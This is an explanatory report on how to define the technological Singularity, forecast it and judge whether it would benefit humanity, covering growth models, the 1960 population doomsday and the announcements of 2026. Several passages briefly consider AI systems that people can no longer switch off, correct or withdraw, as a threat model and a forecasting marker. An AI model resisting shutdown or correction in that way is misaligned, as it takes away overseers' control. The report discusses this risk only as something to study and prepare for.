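# Whether the Singularity will be net beneficial, and how to estimate the odds

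## What the question asks

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, especially machine intelligence, advances so fast and changes human life so deeply that nobody can forecast what comes after it. Some writers expect it to end disease and poverty, others expect it to end the human species, and many take both possibilities seriously. Judging whether it will be good for humanity on balance therefore requires probabilities, a standard of good, and something to compare the result with. The word "Singularity" also causes some confusion because it has gained several meanings since the 1950s.

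### The word and its three meanings

The term "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. Ulam was summarising the conversation, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, as with 1/*x* at *x* = 0. Ulam did not mention thinking machines in that sentence or say whether the change would be welcome.

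The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in two papers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Whether it led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded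 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a 1983 magazine article and again ten years later in a much more influential essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The essay describes a point at which people must discard their models of the world because a new reality has taken over. The cause would be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which could arise in computers, in large networks, in people closely coupled to computers, or through biology. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, since progress without it would yield only "a glut of technical riches". He also addressed the danger that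 Good had mentioned only in a proviso, and rejected the hope that such a machine would remain humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers in the book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil argued from exponential growth that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its first years. The chapter is mostly hopeful, and its quotation of Good on the last invention stops just before the condition about docility. But Kurzweil also called the period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and granted that it would give people more power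 to act on their destructive inclinations.

By this time the word covered three distinct ideas, which Yudkowsky (2007) separated in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. Kurzweil's idea is accelerating change. Technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the bold version, progress follows curves smooth enough for people to predict when inventions will arrive. Vinge's idea is a limit on prediction. Minds smarter than any human would make the future different in kind, and in the bold version nobody less intelligent could foresee any of it. Good's idea is self-improving machine intelligence. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the bold version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like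 a nuclear chain reaction.

The bold versions contradict one another, although the modest ones support one another. For example, someone might predict what the world will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. This assumes we can know what superhuman minds will do, which the bold version of the limit on prediction rules out. It also assumes that progress will continue at a human pace, which would not hold in a chain reaction of self-improvement.

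On a stricter reading, the Singularity is a mathematical one, in which growth passes every finite level in a finite time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that computers with human-level ability take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed would pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, both note that physics forbids this, but they think computing could go very far before it met a physical limit. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adds that many advocates argue only for exponential growth, such as 2<sup>*t*</sup>, which is finite at every date. A true singularity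 requires a function like 1/(1 − *t*), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 1.

The name is a metaphor, and it reminds most readers of the singularity inside a black hole, from which no light returns. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, observed that this image hides such distractions as "how good something is supposed to be for you", which is the main concern for anyone asking about benefit. A usable definition draws on each of the three meanings. The Singularity is a period of technological change, driven mainly by machine intelligence, that is too fast and deep for present forecasts to extend beyond it. Someone can accept this definition without believing in infinite growth or any of the dates that advocates have proposed.

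The question is current in late 2026 because AI systems now produce original research in mathematics. In September the AI company OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In October it released 377 further results, most of them from a single prompt, according to press coverage that Torres (2026) gathered in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).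 These results do not amount to Good's loop, because Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, and because skill at proving theorems is different from skill at building a better prover. Walsh counts that distinction among the strongest arguments against a runaway. Hardware also limits automated AI research. The research organisation Forethought, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expects machines to take over improving AI software first and producing chips last. Chip production also has the longest delays, because it requires new factories.

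### Four questions in one

In this report, "the transition" means the change, sudden or gradual, from the present human condition to whatever follows the Singularity. Asking whether the transition will be good raises four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

The question Chalmers analyses most closely is whether the transition will happen at all. The argument has three steps: people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human; that AI will lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and that in turn will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers says each step holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest, or a deliberate ban. Walsh disputes the last step. If each redesign of a machine adds only half as much intelligence as the one before, the machine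 can improve forever without ever exceeding double its original intelligence. Walsh still expected machines to surpass humans, but without a runaway increase in intelligence. Neither argument addresses whether the result would be good.

The same technology could affect people very differently depending on how the transition happens and how fast. Hutter contrasts an inward explosion, in which machines turn a fixed stock of matter into ever better computers, with an outward one, in which they turn more and more matter into computers. People who stay outside could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, though they would soon cease to understand it. In an outward explosion, they would have to compete for resources with minds superior to their own, and would probably lose. Forethought distinguishes an explosion that better software can drive alone from one that also needs better chip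 designs, and from one that needs more chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, so a software-only explosion would leave the least time to correct mistakes.

The answer also depends on the value of the endpoints, the lasting conditions in which the transition could leave the world. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race, an arms race of warring machines and the power to destroy the planet among the dangers. Vinge thought that extinction might not be the worst case, and doubted that even the best case would fit ordinary moral categories. The 1993 essay says the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame presupposes separate individuals, and minds that can copy and merge are no longer separate. This objection concerns the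 standard of value rather than any forecast. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who criticises the singularity hypothesis, describes the Singularity as a discontinuity after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents, which also leaves the value of the outcome open.

The transition is net beneficial if, once its gains and losses are weighed by a stated standard, it is better than the baseline, the course of events it is compared with. Good and Vinge had very different baselines in mind. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. If that is right, even a dangerous machine may be better than none. Vinge imagined that if the Singularity never came, computer hardware would level off at a very high standard, and people would probably regard the result as a golden age, though also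 as the end of progress. The transition would have to go much better to improve on Vinge's baseline than on Good's.

Good and Vinge disagreed about what would happen, but two people can also reach opposite verdicts while agreeing on every forecast. Suppose Ana and Ben both think that a fast transition has an 80% chance of ending well, that a slower one has a 90% chance of reaching the same good result, and that with no transition life would stay much as it is. Ana compares the fast transition with no transition, thinks the good result is worth a 20% risk, and calls the fast transition beneficial. Ben compares it with the slower transition, which offers the same result at half the risk, and calls it a mistake. More evidence about AI would not resolve their disagreement, which is about what to compare the fast transition with.

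### Probability, value and two terms for the extremes

The Singularity has no past cases to count, so a probability for it has to be a degree of belief. Giving something a probability of 70% means being as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. Chalmers was stating a degree of belief when he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

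A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. The chance of a wet pavement is low on most days, but given rain it is close to one. The chance that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Someone who gives Chalmers's three steps 70%, 80% and 90%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, should give the whole chain 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. "The chance of a good Singularity" is often misunderstood because it can mean either a conditional probability or the probability of the whole chain. If the transition has a 60% chance of happening and, given that it happens, a 50% chance of being good, the phrase may mean that 50%, or it may mean the 30% chance that the transition will happen and be good. The 50% is the figure for judging the transition.

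Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying £50 has an expected value of £5. By Ulam's account, von Neumann applied similar arithmetic to his own career around 1930. He calculated that the expected number of professorial appointments in German universities over three years was three, for 40 junior lecturers, which gave them an average chance of 7.5%. Most of the lecturers were counting on a professorship soon.

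Ana and Ben can also disagree about how bad extinction would be. Suppose they share a baseline this time, and agree that the transition has a 90% chance of giving everyone a long and healthy life, which both score at +10, and a 10% chance of causing extinction. Ana scores extinction at −50 for the lives it would cut short, and gets an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4. Ben also counts the later generations who would have lived under the baseline, so he scores extinction at −200 and gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Ben thinks the transition is a bad bet even though he agrees it is very likely to turn out well. "More likely than not to be good" and "good in expectation" are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own argument.

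The outcome that divides Ana and Ben is an example of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, but a plague that killed half the population would not, provided that civilisation recovered. Technological maturity is a level of capability close to the highest that is physically attainable. A civilisation would be mature in computing if its computers did nearly as much with each gram of matter as the laws of physics allow, and Hutter judged the computers of 2012 to be very far from that point. Maturity refers only to capability, so a mature civilisation could be a happy one or a permanent tyranny.

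An estimate built from these parts has to proceed in order. The first step is to decide what to forecast, since a dated event and a direction of change call for different evidence. The next is to define what counts as a benefit, for whom, and against which baseline. The third is to examine the path, which includes testing a popular comparison of civilisation to a rocket that must escape gravity or fall back before relying on it. One can then list the endpoints, leaving room for those nobody has thought of, assign them probabilities, and revise these as evidence arrives. After checking the result against surveys and expert forecasts, the last step is to ask what odds would justify going ahead.

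## Choosing between a date and a direction

Some writers treat the Singularity as an event and try to predict the year it will happen. Others treat it as a direction of change, already under way and faster in some fields than in others, and try to predict where it is leading. Anyone putting odds on the outcome has to choose which to forecast. A forecast of an event can be proved wrong on a known day, as a famous one was on 13 November 2026. A forecast of a direction is harder to refute but also harder to act on, because people can't tell from it when to act.

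### How a growth curve produces a date

Most proposed dates come from fitting a curve to past growth and extending it. Whether that curve has a special date depends on how strongly growth responds to size.

In the simplest case, growth is proportional to size. Savings at a fixed rate of interest behave this way, since twice the money earns twice the interest. If *x* is the size and *a* the growth rate, then d*x*/d*t* = *ax*, and *x* grows exponentially, in proportion to *e*<sup>*at*</sup>. Each doubling takes the same time whatever the sum, about 14 years at 5% a year, so no year on the curve differs in kind from any other.

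Now suppose that doubling the size more than doubles the growth. A feedback loop in which better machines help people build better machines could have this effect. A convenient family of equations for it is

d*x*/d*t* = *x*<sup>(*n*+1)/*n*</sup>, with *x* = 1 at *t* = 0.

Dividing both sides by the power of *x* and integrating gives *n*(1 − *x*<sup>−1/*n*</sup>) = *t*, and solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*n*/(*n* − *t*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

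When *t* reaches *n*, the denominator is zero and *x* is infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth. With *n* = 1, the formula becomes 1/(1 − *t*), Walsh's example of a true singularity. As *n* increases, the exponent (*n* + 1)/*n* falls towards 1, *x* becomes infinite at a later date, and the curve approaches an ordinary exponential.

The date is extremely sensitive to the exponent. Take something that starts at size 1 and grows at first by 5% a year, so that one unit of time in the formula equals 20 years:

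| Exponent | Size after 20 years | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 2.72 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | after 200 years |
| 1.2 | 3.05 | after 100 years |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | after 40 years |

After 20 years, the sizes for exponents of 1 and 1.2 differ by only 12%, which is within the error of many historical records. Yet only the curve with an exponent of 1.2 ever reaches infinity, which it does in a century.

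### The population doomsday of 2026

The best-known calculation of this kind is about human population. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that put "doomsday" on Friday, 13 November 2026. They calculated that the population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

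In an essay released through the SSC Podcast (2019), Scott Alexander introduces the problem with two simpler models, neither of which resembles human history. In a Garden of Eden where food never runs out and the population doubles every generation, two people become more than 18 quintillion by the sixty-fourth generation. On an island with coconuts for only 100 people, the population grows to 100 and stays there.

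Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot started from a difference between people and other animals. Crowding usually slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hazards and improving its living conditions, and its growth rate may rise with its size. The authors fitted this idea to 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

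*N* = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The typical gap between formula and data was about 7%. The 0.99 plays the part of *n* in the equations above, so the number of people added each year was roughly proportional to the square of the population. Each doubling therefore took about half of the time that remained. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling should have taken about 33 years, the one after it about 17, and so on.

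The formula worked well for a generation. It gives 2.8 billion people for the start of 1960, when there were about 3 billion. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was even ahead of the formula's schedule. After that, it quickly fell behind. For the start of 2025 the formula gives 96 billion people, nearly twelve times the real figure of just over 8 billion.

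The exact day was a joke: the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also said the paper gave its date a margin of error of five and a half years either way, which runs from 2021 to 2032. That margin measures only how precisely the data locate the date if growth keeps following the same law. It leaves out the chance that growth will stop following that law, which is how the forecast failed.

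Even someone who accepts the law can fit the data with quite different dates. *End of the world in 2026?*, an interactive demonstration of the model, shows that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is raised from 0.99 to 1.17. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that population growth was exponential at first, became hyperbolic around 1700, and pointed to a singularity in 2030. The closeness of 2030 to the original date is poor evidence that the trend still holds, because a hyperbola that passes through 3 billion in 1960 and becomes infinite in 2030 would give 30 billion people in 2023.

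Cohen attributes the break to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility von Foerster had not allowed for. The model depended on a loop in which more people produced better living conditions, which in turn produced more people. The second step failed because richer families did not keep having more children.

Commentators disagree about whether the prediction's failure would have surprised its authors. In a reflection published in *Science* in 2026, as the date approached, Javier Birchenall credited the paper with an innovation in modelling and some early successes, and recorded its eventual failure. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the tongue-in-cheek spirit of the original. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits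 to slow population growth. The paper's closing pages support this account. They propose a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population that would hold numbers steady by cutting family size to a little over two children. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* also reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population.

So Rocha is right about the authors, and Cohen is right about the formula, which has no term for anything that would slow growth. Data from the centuries before growth slowed could not have shown when it would slow. A shortage of chips or money, or a change in the law, could slow a feedback loop in AI. Hyperbolic population growth ended because parents wanted fewer children, which would not limit the number of machines.

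### Fitting a curve to AI progress

Pedersen (2026), in *The singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, applied the same method to AI, half in jest, using five measures of progress: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the interval between major releases; the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot; and the number of papers in the past year about "emergent" behaviour, which appears in AI systems without anyone having designed it. Pedersen fitted each series with a curve of the form *k*/(*t*<sub>s</sub> − *t*) + *c*, which becomes infinite at the date *t*<sub>s</sub>.

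Fitting all five series together produced no date. The best *t*<sub>s</sub> was always the latest the search allowed, because straight lines fitted most of the data best, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity far in the future is almost a straight line. Pedersen then checked each series separately for a date that fitted better than the dates on either side of it. Only the count of papers had one, in 2034. After a reader pointed out that three exam scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because the scores didn't affect it.

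Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The result about excitement is a useful warning, because a feeling that everything is speeding up may partly reflect how much people are writing about it. The result about machines is much weaker, because the measures used would have been unlikely to reveal a hyperbola in AI capability even if there was one. An exam score cannot exceed 100%, so it could not curve towards infinity however capable the machines became. The same is true of a share of code, for which there were only two data points. The series on cost used logarithms, and a straight line in logarithms is exponential growth.

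A more familiar extrapolation from hardware predicts that if the computing power $1,000 buys keeps growing exponentially, it will match all human brains combined by about 2045. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* lists four faults in this reasoning. Transistors are shrinking more slowly than before. Software matters as much as hardware, and software breakthroughs don't follow a smooth curve. A single discovery can lead to far more progress than expected, as happened with neural networks around 2012. Progress also needs a stable society. Transpolitica therefore recommends giving the probability that the Singularity will have arrived by a certain date instead of predicting a single year.

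### The case for a direction

Kevin Kelly goes further, arguing that the date is an illusion. His Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he wrote twenty years ago and has since reposted, criticizes charts in which a line runs almost flat for decades and then shoots upward at the right-hand edge. Any exponential looks like this, wherever the chart ends. If something doubles every two years, it doubles five times in a decade, so the last ten years of a long chart always account for 31/32 of the final height. Extending the chart by ten years makes the old rise look flat and puts a new one at the new edge.

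Kelly illustrates this with a chart on which Kurzweil plotted the major events of history, with ever shorter gaps between them. The chart stopped 30 years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, the line pointed to a singularity right now. Kelly calls the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us", because Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity due in 1800.

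Kelly's argument is sound for exponential curves but does not cover hyperbolic ones, which reach infinity at a fixed date however they are plotted. Doubling times can distinguish the two. If successive doublings take two years each, the growth is exponential. If they take four years, then two, then one, the growth is hyperbolic, and if that pattern held, all the remaining doublings would happen within one more year.

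Kelly also argues that people living through a transition cannot see the new level of organisation until they have reached it. Language changed human life completely, but people acquired it gradually. Kelly says that nobody at a campfire 100,000 years ago could ever have announced to the others that they were all talking. Templeton's 2004 post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* makes a similar point, that nobody can name the second at which a language capable of Shakespeare arose.

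The uneven progress of present-day AI also fits a gradual picture. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in September that the Singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads the dishwasher, but no longer expects to prove theorems that need a human to prove them. On this view, the Singularity reaches mathematicians years before plumbers, so a single date for everyone would be meaningless.

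This view is attractive in practice because it implies that people can influence the transition throughout. If the transition takes decades, people can notice and correct a bad law or a badly designed system, so no single decision has to be perfect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a sustainable trajectory similarly emphasizes the path. Measuring progress along a path also keeps attention on whether things are getting better or worse, which is more relevant than any date to whether the Singularity will be beneficial.

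### The case for an event

Some changes are irreversible, and people can influence them only up to a certain point, which may pass unnoticed. Extinction is the clearest example. Another would be losing the ability to switch off or correct the AI systems people depend on. Transpolitica defines the Singularity as a radical discontinuity that takes a decade at most, and argues that it will probably be too late to react once superintelligent AI has emerged, so all the useful work has to be done beforehand.

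The discontinuity might be much shorter than a decade. Brian Atkins, in a comment under Templeton's post, objected that a rapidly self-improving process would let people look back and date the change to "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018". The year was wrong, but the argument still holds. Language took a very long time to develop because human brains and cultures had to change, and software can improve without either changing.

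A further argument goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. In an 1873 essay quoted by Transpolitica, he described "singular points" where an influence too small for anyone to take into account can have enormous results. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, the spark that sets a forest on fire, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Similarly, an imperceptible step can decide which of two valleys a traveller on a watershed goes down into. A point is singular in Maxwell's sense when small causes decide between very different outcomes, so prediction fails there. This sense involves no infinite quantity or accelerating curve.

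If the transition contains points like these, the odds of a good outcome may stay near 50% for years and then jump almost to 0% or 100% because of something minor, such as which of two laboratories finishes a system first or whether one engineer reports a fault. Anyone estimating the odds would want to know whether such a point is still ahead.

Laws and plans also need triggers. An inspector has to know what day a duty takes effect, and a company that promises to stop under dangerous conditions has to specify those conditions. "AI is becoming more capable" cannot serve as a trigger because it has been true every year for decades. A government that waits for a trend to become worrying enough will have no particular day on which to act.

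### How each side answers the other

People who expect the Singularity to be an event can accept everything Kelly says about curves and still believe in thresholds, since a quantity may change smoothly while its effects change abruptly. Water warms one degree at a time and then boils. Another commenter under Templeton's post, Brian Hurt, proposed the name "technological phase change" because the rules for ice do not describe water. Hurt added that part of a block can melt while the rest stays frozen. By this analogy, each place could cross a threshold without there being a single date for the whole, which partly supports both sides.

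Kelly's argument about perception is also a problem for the direction view, because gradual change helps only people who are measuring it. If people inside a transition cannot perceive it, they will not know when their chances to steer are running out, and life will seem ordinary until the rules have already changed.

People who favor a direction over a date have a good reply to Maxwell. By his own account, singular points are too small to notice in advance, so nobody can schedule them or write them into a law. They are also very numerous, since any spark or careless word might be one. This supports constant care over a long period more than preparation for a single day. But irreversibility remains a problem, because some steps along the way still can't be undone.

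They can also point out that triggers have a poor record. Lawmakers move dates. Pedersen cites the European Union, which has delayed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until at least 2027. People also move thresholds. Aaronson describes a "shell game" in which somebody asks to be woken when AI does a certain thing, then, once AI does it, explains why it did not count and names something else. A threshold can even do harm if people take it as permission to relax until it is reached.

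Much of this dispute is empirical and depends on how long people will have between the first clear signs of the transition and the loss of their ability to correct it. If they have three days, the event view is right for practical purposes, and preparation has to be complete beforehand. If they have thirty years, the direction view is a better guide. Curve-fitting cannot tell us how long they will have, because the point where a fitted curve reaches infinity is only the point where the fitted law must fail. A forecaster in 2026 should give some probability to both possibilities.

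### The announcements of 2026

Several prominent people said in 2026 that the Singularity had begun, so the two views can be tested in practice. Mullick (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcast *Relentless* in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and expected it to be "hugely positive". By Mullick's account, the claim rested on a feedback loop, in which developers use AI to write software, do research and improve the systems behind the next models. It did not require AI to be smarter than people at everything.

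Franco Scapin, a co-founder of Rocbird, told Revista Mercado (*Un especialista cuestionó la idea de que la IA ya esté en*, 2026) that the remark was just one answer in an hour-long interview, with no technical demonstration behind it. He also noted that "singularity" has no agreed definition, and that Altman's phrase "gentle singularity" is even more open to interpretation.

Other industry leaders disagreed about how far along the singularity was. IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity in May, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed such talk as speculation. All of these people have a stake in the question, and the article also reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public later in the year.

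On 22 November Elon Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." The quote is from the headline of Mark (2026), in *Elon Musk*. A forum post by srmanuel (2026), in *Welcome to the Singularity*, says Musk used the same welcome that day for a claimed 25-fold improvement in the safety of Tesla's driving software. Both sources are weak, but if he did write the second post, he was using "Singularity" for both superhuman intelligence and a better driving program, and no single event could mark the arrival of both.

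Aaronson's statements are more careful, because they come with a test. In September Aaronson asked whether the previous few weeks' news, sent back twenty years, would have looked to readers then like the beginning of an AI Singularity, and answered yes. On 26 November, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson wrote that the past week looked and felt the way the beginning of the singularity had always seemed likely to. @Alvy (2026) gives the remark in Spanish in *Singulari-ya*. The test keeps the threshold fixed, since readers in 2006 cannot change theirs, but it only checks whether events resemble what those readers would have expected a Singularity to look like. People in 2006 may have picked solved mathematical problems as a warning sign because they assumed that a machine able to solve them could do nearly everything else too, and that assumption could have been wrong.

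VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days that November. Besides the Riemann proof, AI systems helped produce a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, near-simultaneous proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes, and a series of solutions to combinatorial problems, some from a 16-year-old with a laptop. The article concludes that a threshold "has clearly been crossed", but that this is not yet a post-human Singularity because human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results.

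People can also agree on a test and disagree on the answer. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that two South African experts did this when they responded to Altman's claim. It can easily happen when the test involves a matter of degree. Suppose the test is whether AI is improving itself. Altman could point to models that write the software for their successors, and the sceptics in Mullick's report could point to the people who set the objectives, build the infrastructure and evaluate the results. Both descriptions are accurate. The two sides disagree about how small the human share must become before AI counts as improving itself.

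If the Singularity is an event, the announcements are hard to believe, because they give different beginnings and only Aaronson offers a test, which depends on judging a resemblance. If it is a direction, the announcers nearly agree with one another and even with the sceptics, since few people deny that AI is advancing very fast and increasingly helps to build its successors. But it is easy to agree on a direction, because it rules out so little. The announcements also conflict with Kelly's claim that nobody can perceive a transition from inside it, so either Kelly or the announcers were wrong.

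### Forecasting markers

A forecaster can keep the strengths of both views by treating the Singularity as a direction and attaching dates only to markers along the way. A marker is an observable result defined in advance, precisely enough that people who disagree about the Singularity can agree on whether the marker has been reached.

The Riemann hypothesis was a marker of this sort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), calls it the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Because a computer can check the proof, people did not end up arguing about definitions when deciding whether AI had reached the marker. But the forecasts were far off, since according to Yudkowsky, forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035 a week earlier. In *The stochastic parrots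 have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that somebody at a dinner the evening before the news asked whether it would take several more years, and that he advised the others not to be sure of such things anymore.

Reaching a marker still leaves open what it indicates. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the material is not immediately deadly, but the process might carry over. In Yudkowsky's view, methods that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. That is a prediction, and it calls for a marker of its own. One marker is therefore never enough, and a useful set would cover the points on which the two views disagree:

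| Marker | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| An AI system designs and trains a more capable successor, and no person makes a choice between start and finish | Whether the feedback loop still needs people |
| Three doublings in a row, on a fixed measure of capability with no ceiling, each take clearly less time than the one before | Whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic |
| A large economy grows by more than 10% a year for three years, mainly because of AI | Whether change has spread beyond a few fields |
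| Operators try to withdraw a widely used AI system and fail for a month | Whether mistakes are still reversible |

Each marker needs a forecast in the form Transpolitica recommends, as a probability by a date. A forecaster might give the marker about a successor a 30% chance by the end of 2028, 60% by 2035 and 80% by 2050, which leaves 20% for later or never. Giving several dates shows how uncertain the forecaster is, which a single year would hide. Governments and companies can also attach duties to the markers. This works better than attaching them to calendar dates, because the duties start early if the technology arrives early. For anything irreversible, the duty has to start at an earlier marker, because a rule requiring operators to be able to withdraw a system is useless once they have failed to withdraw it.

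The remaining precaution is to separate the question of when the Singularity will happen from the question of how good it will be. Altman combined them when he announced the Singularity and called it hugely positive in the same remark, but evidence for an early date affects the odds of a good outcome only if those odds depend on the timing. Suppose a forecaster who assumes the transition will happen gives it a 30% chance of coming before 2030, and thinks it has a 50% chance of going well if it comes that early and a 70% chance if it comes later. The overall chance of a good outcome is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 64%. If the news of November raises the chance of an early transition to 60%, the overall chance falls to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58%. A forecaster who thinks early and late transitions are equally likely to go well should not change their overall estimate because of the new dates.

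## Deciding what counts as a benefit, for whom, and compared with what

After defining the event they want to forecast, forecasters must decide what would make it beneficial. They have to choose whose interests count, what to compare the transition with, how to combine gains and losses, and how good an outcome must be to count as beneficial. Governments make similar choices when they assess a proposed regulation, and several of their rules apply here too.

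### Whose interests count

Economists say that people have standing in an analysis if their gains and losses count in it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA 2024) describe the most inclusive rule, which gives standing to everyone a policy may affect, wherever and whenever they live. EPA also asks analysts to count the same groups in the benefits as in the costs. Anyone who counts trillions of unborn people as victims of extinction must therefore also count them as beneficiaries if the Singularity makes their lives possible.

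People disagree deeply about whether "whenever they live" should cover people who might never exist. People who hold a person-affecting view judge an outcome by its effects on those who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. People who hold an impersonal view also count the lives of possible future people in full, whoever they turn out to be. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) illustrates the difference with a choice between helping a million people now in pain and bringing ten million happy people into existence. On a person-affecting view, helping the million matters more, because nobody suffers by never being created.

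That reason is hard to turn into a consistent rule, though it is appealing. Suppose that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Then a world with an extra person whose life scores 5 is as good as the world without that person, and so is a world where the same person's life scores 10. The two larger worlds must then be equally good, yet the second is plainly better for the extra person.

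The impersonal view also has an uncomfortable result. So many people could live in the future that a tiny change in a very uncertain probability can outweigh almost anything that happens to people now. Nick Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, a reduction of that size, one part in 10<sup>8</sup>, saves a hundred million lives on average.

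Bostrom took the other side in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counted only existing people, and a model of their life expectancy led him to accept even high risks of catastrophe. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objected that the analysis left out people's concern for future generations, ignored what most people say they want, and never mentioned consent. A reply under the forum version of Bostrom's paper, apparently by Bostrom, describes this person-affecting stance as one part of a more plausible view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament". So they agree that the calculation is incomplete. Häggström's point about consent is separate from whether people benefit, because a change can benefit people who never agreed to it and may still have grounds for complaint.

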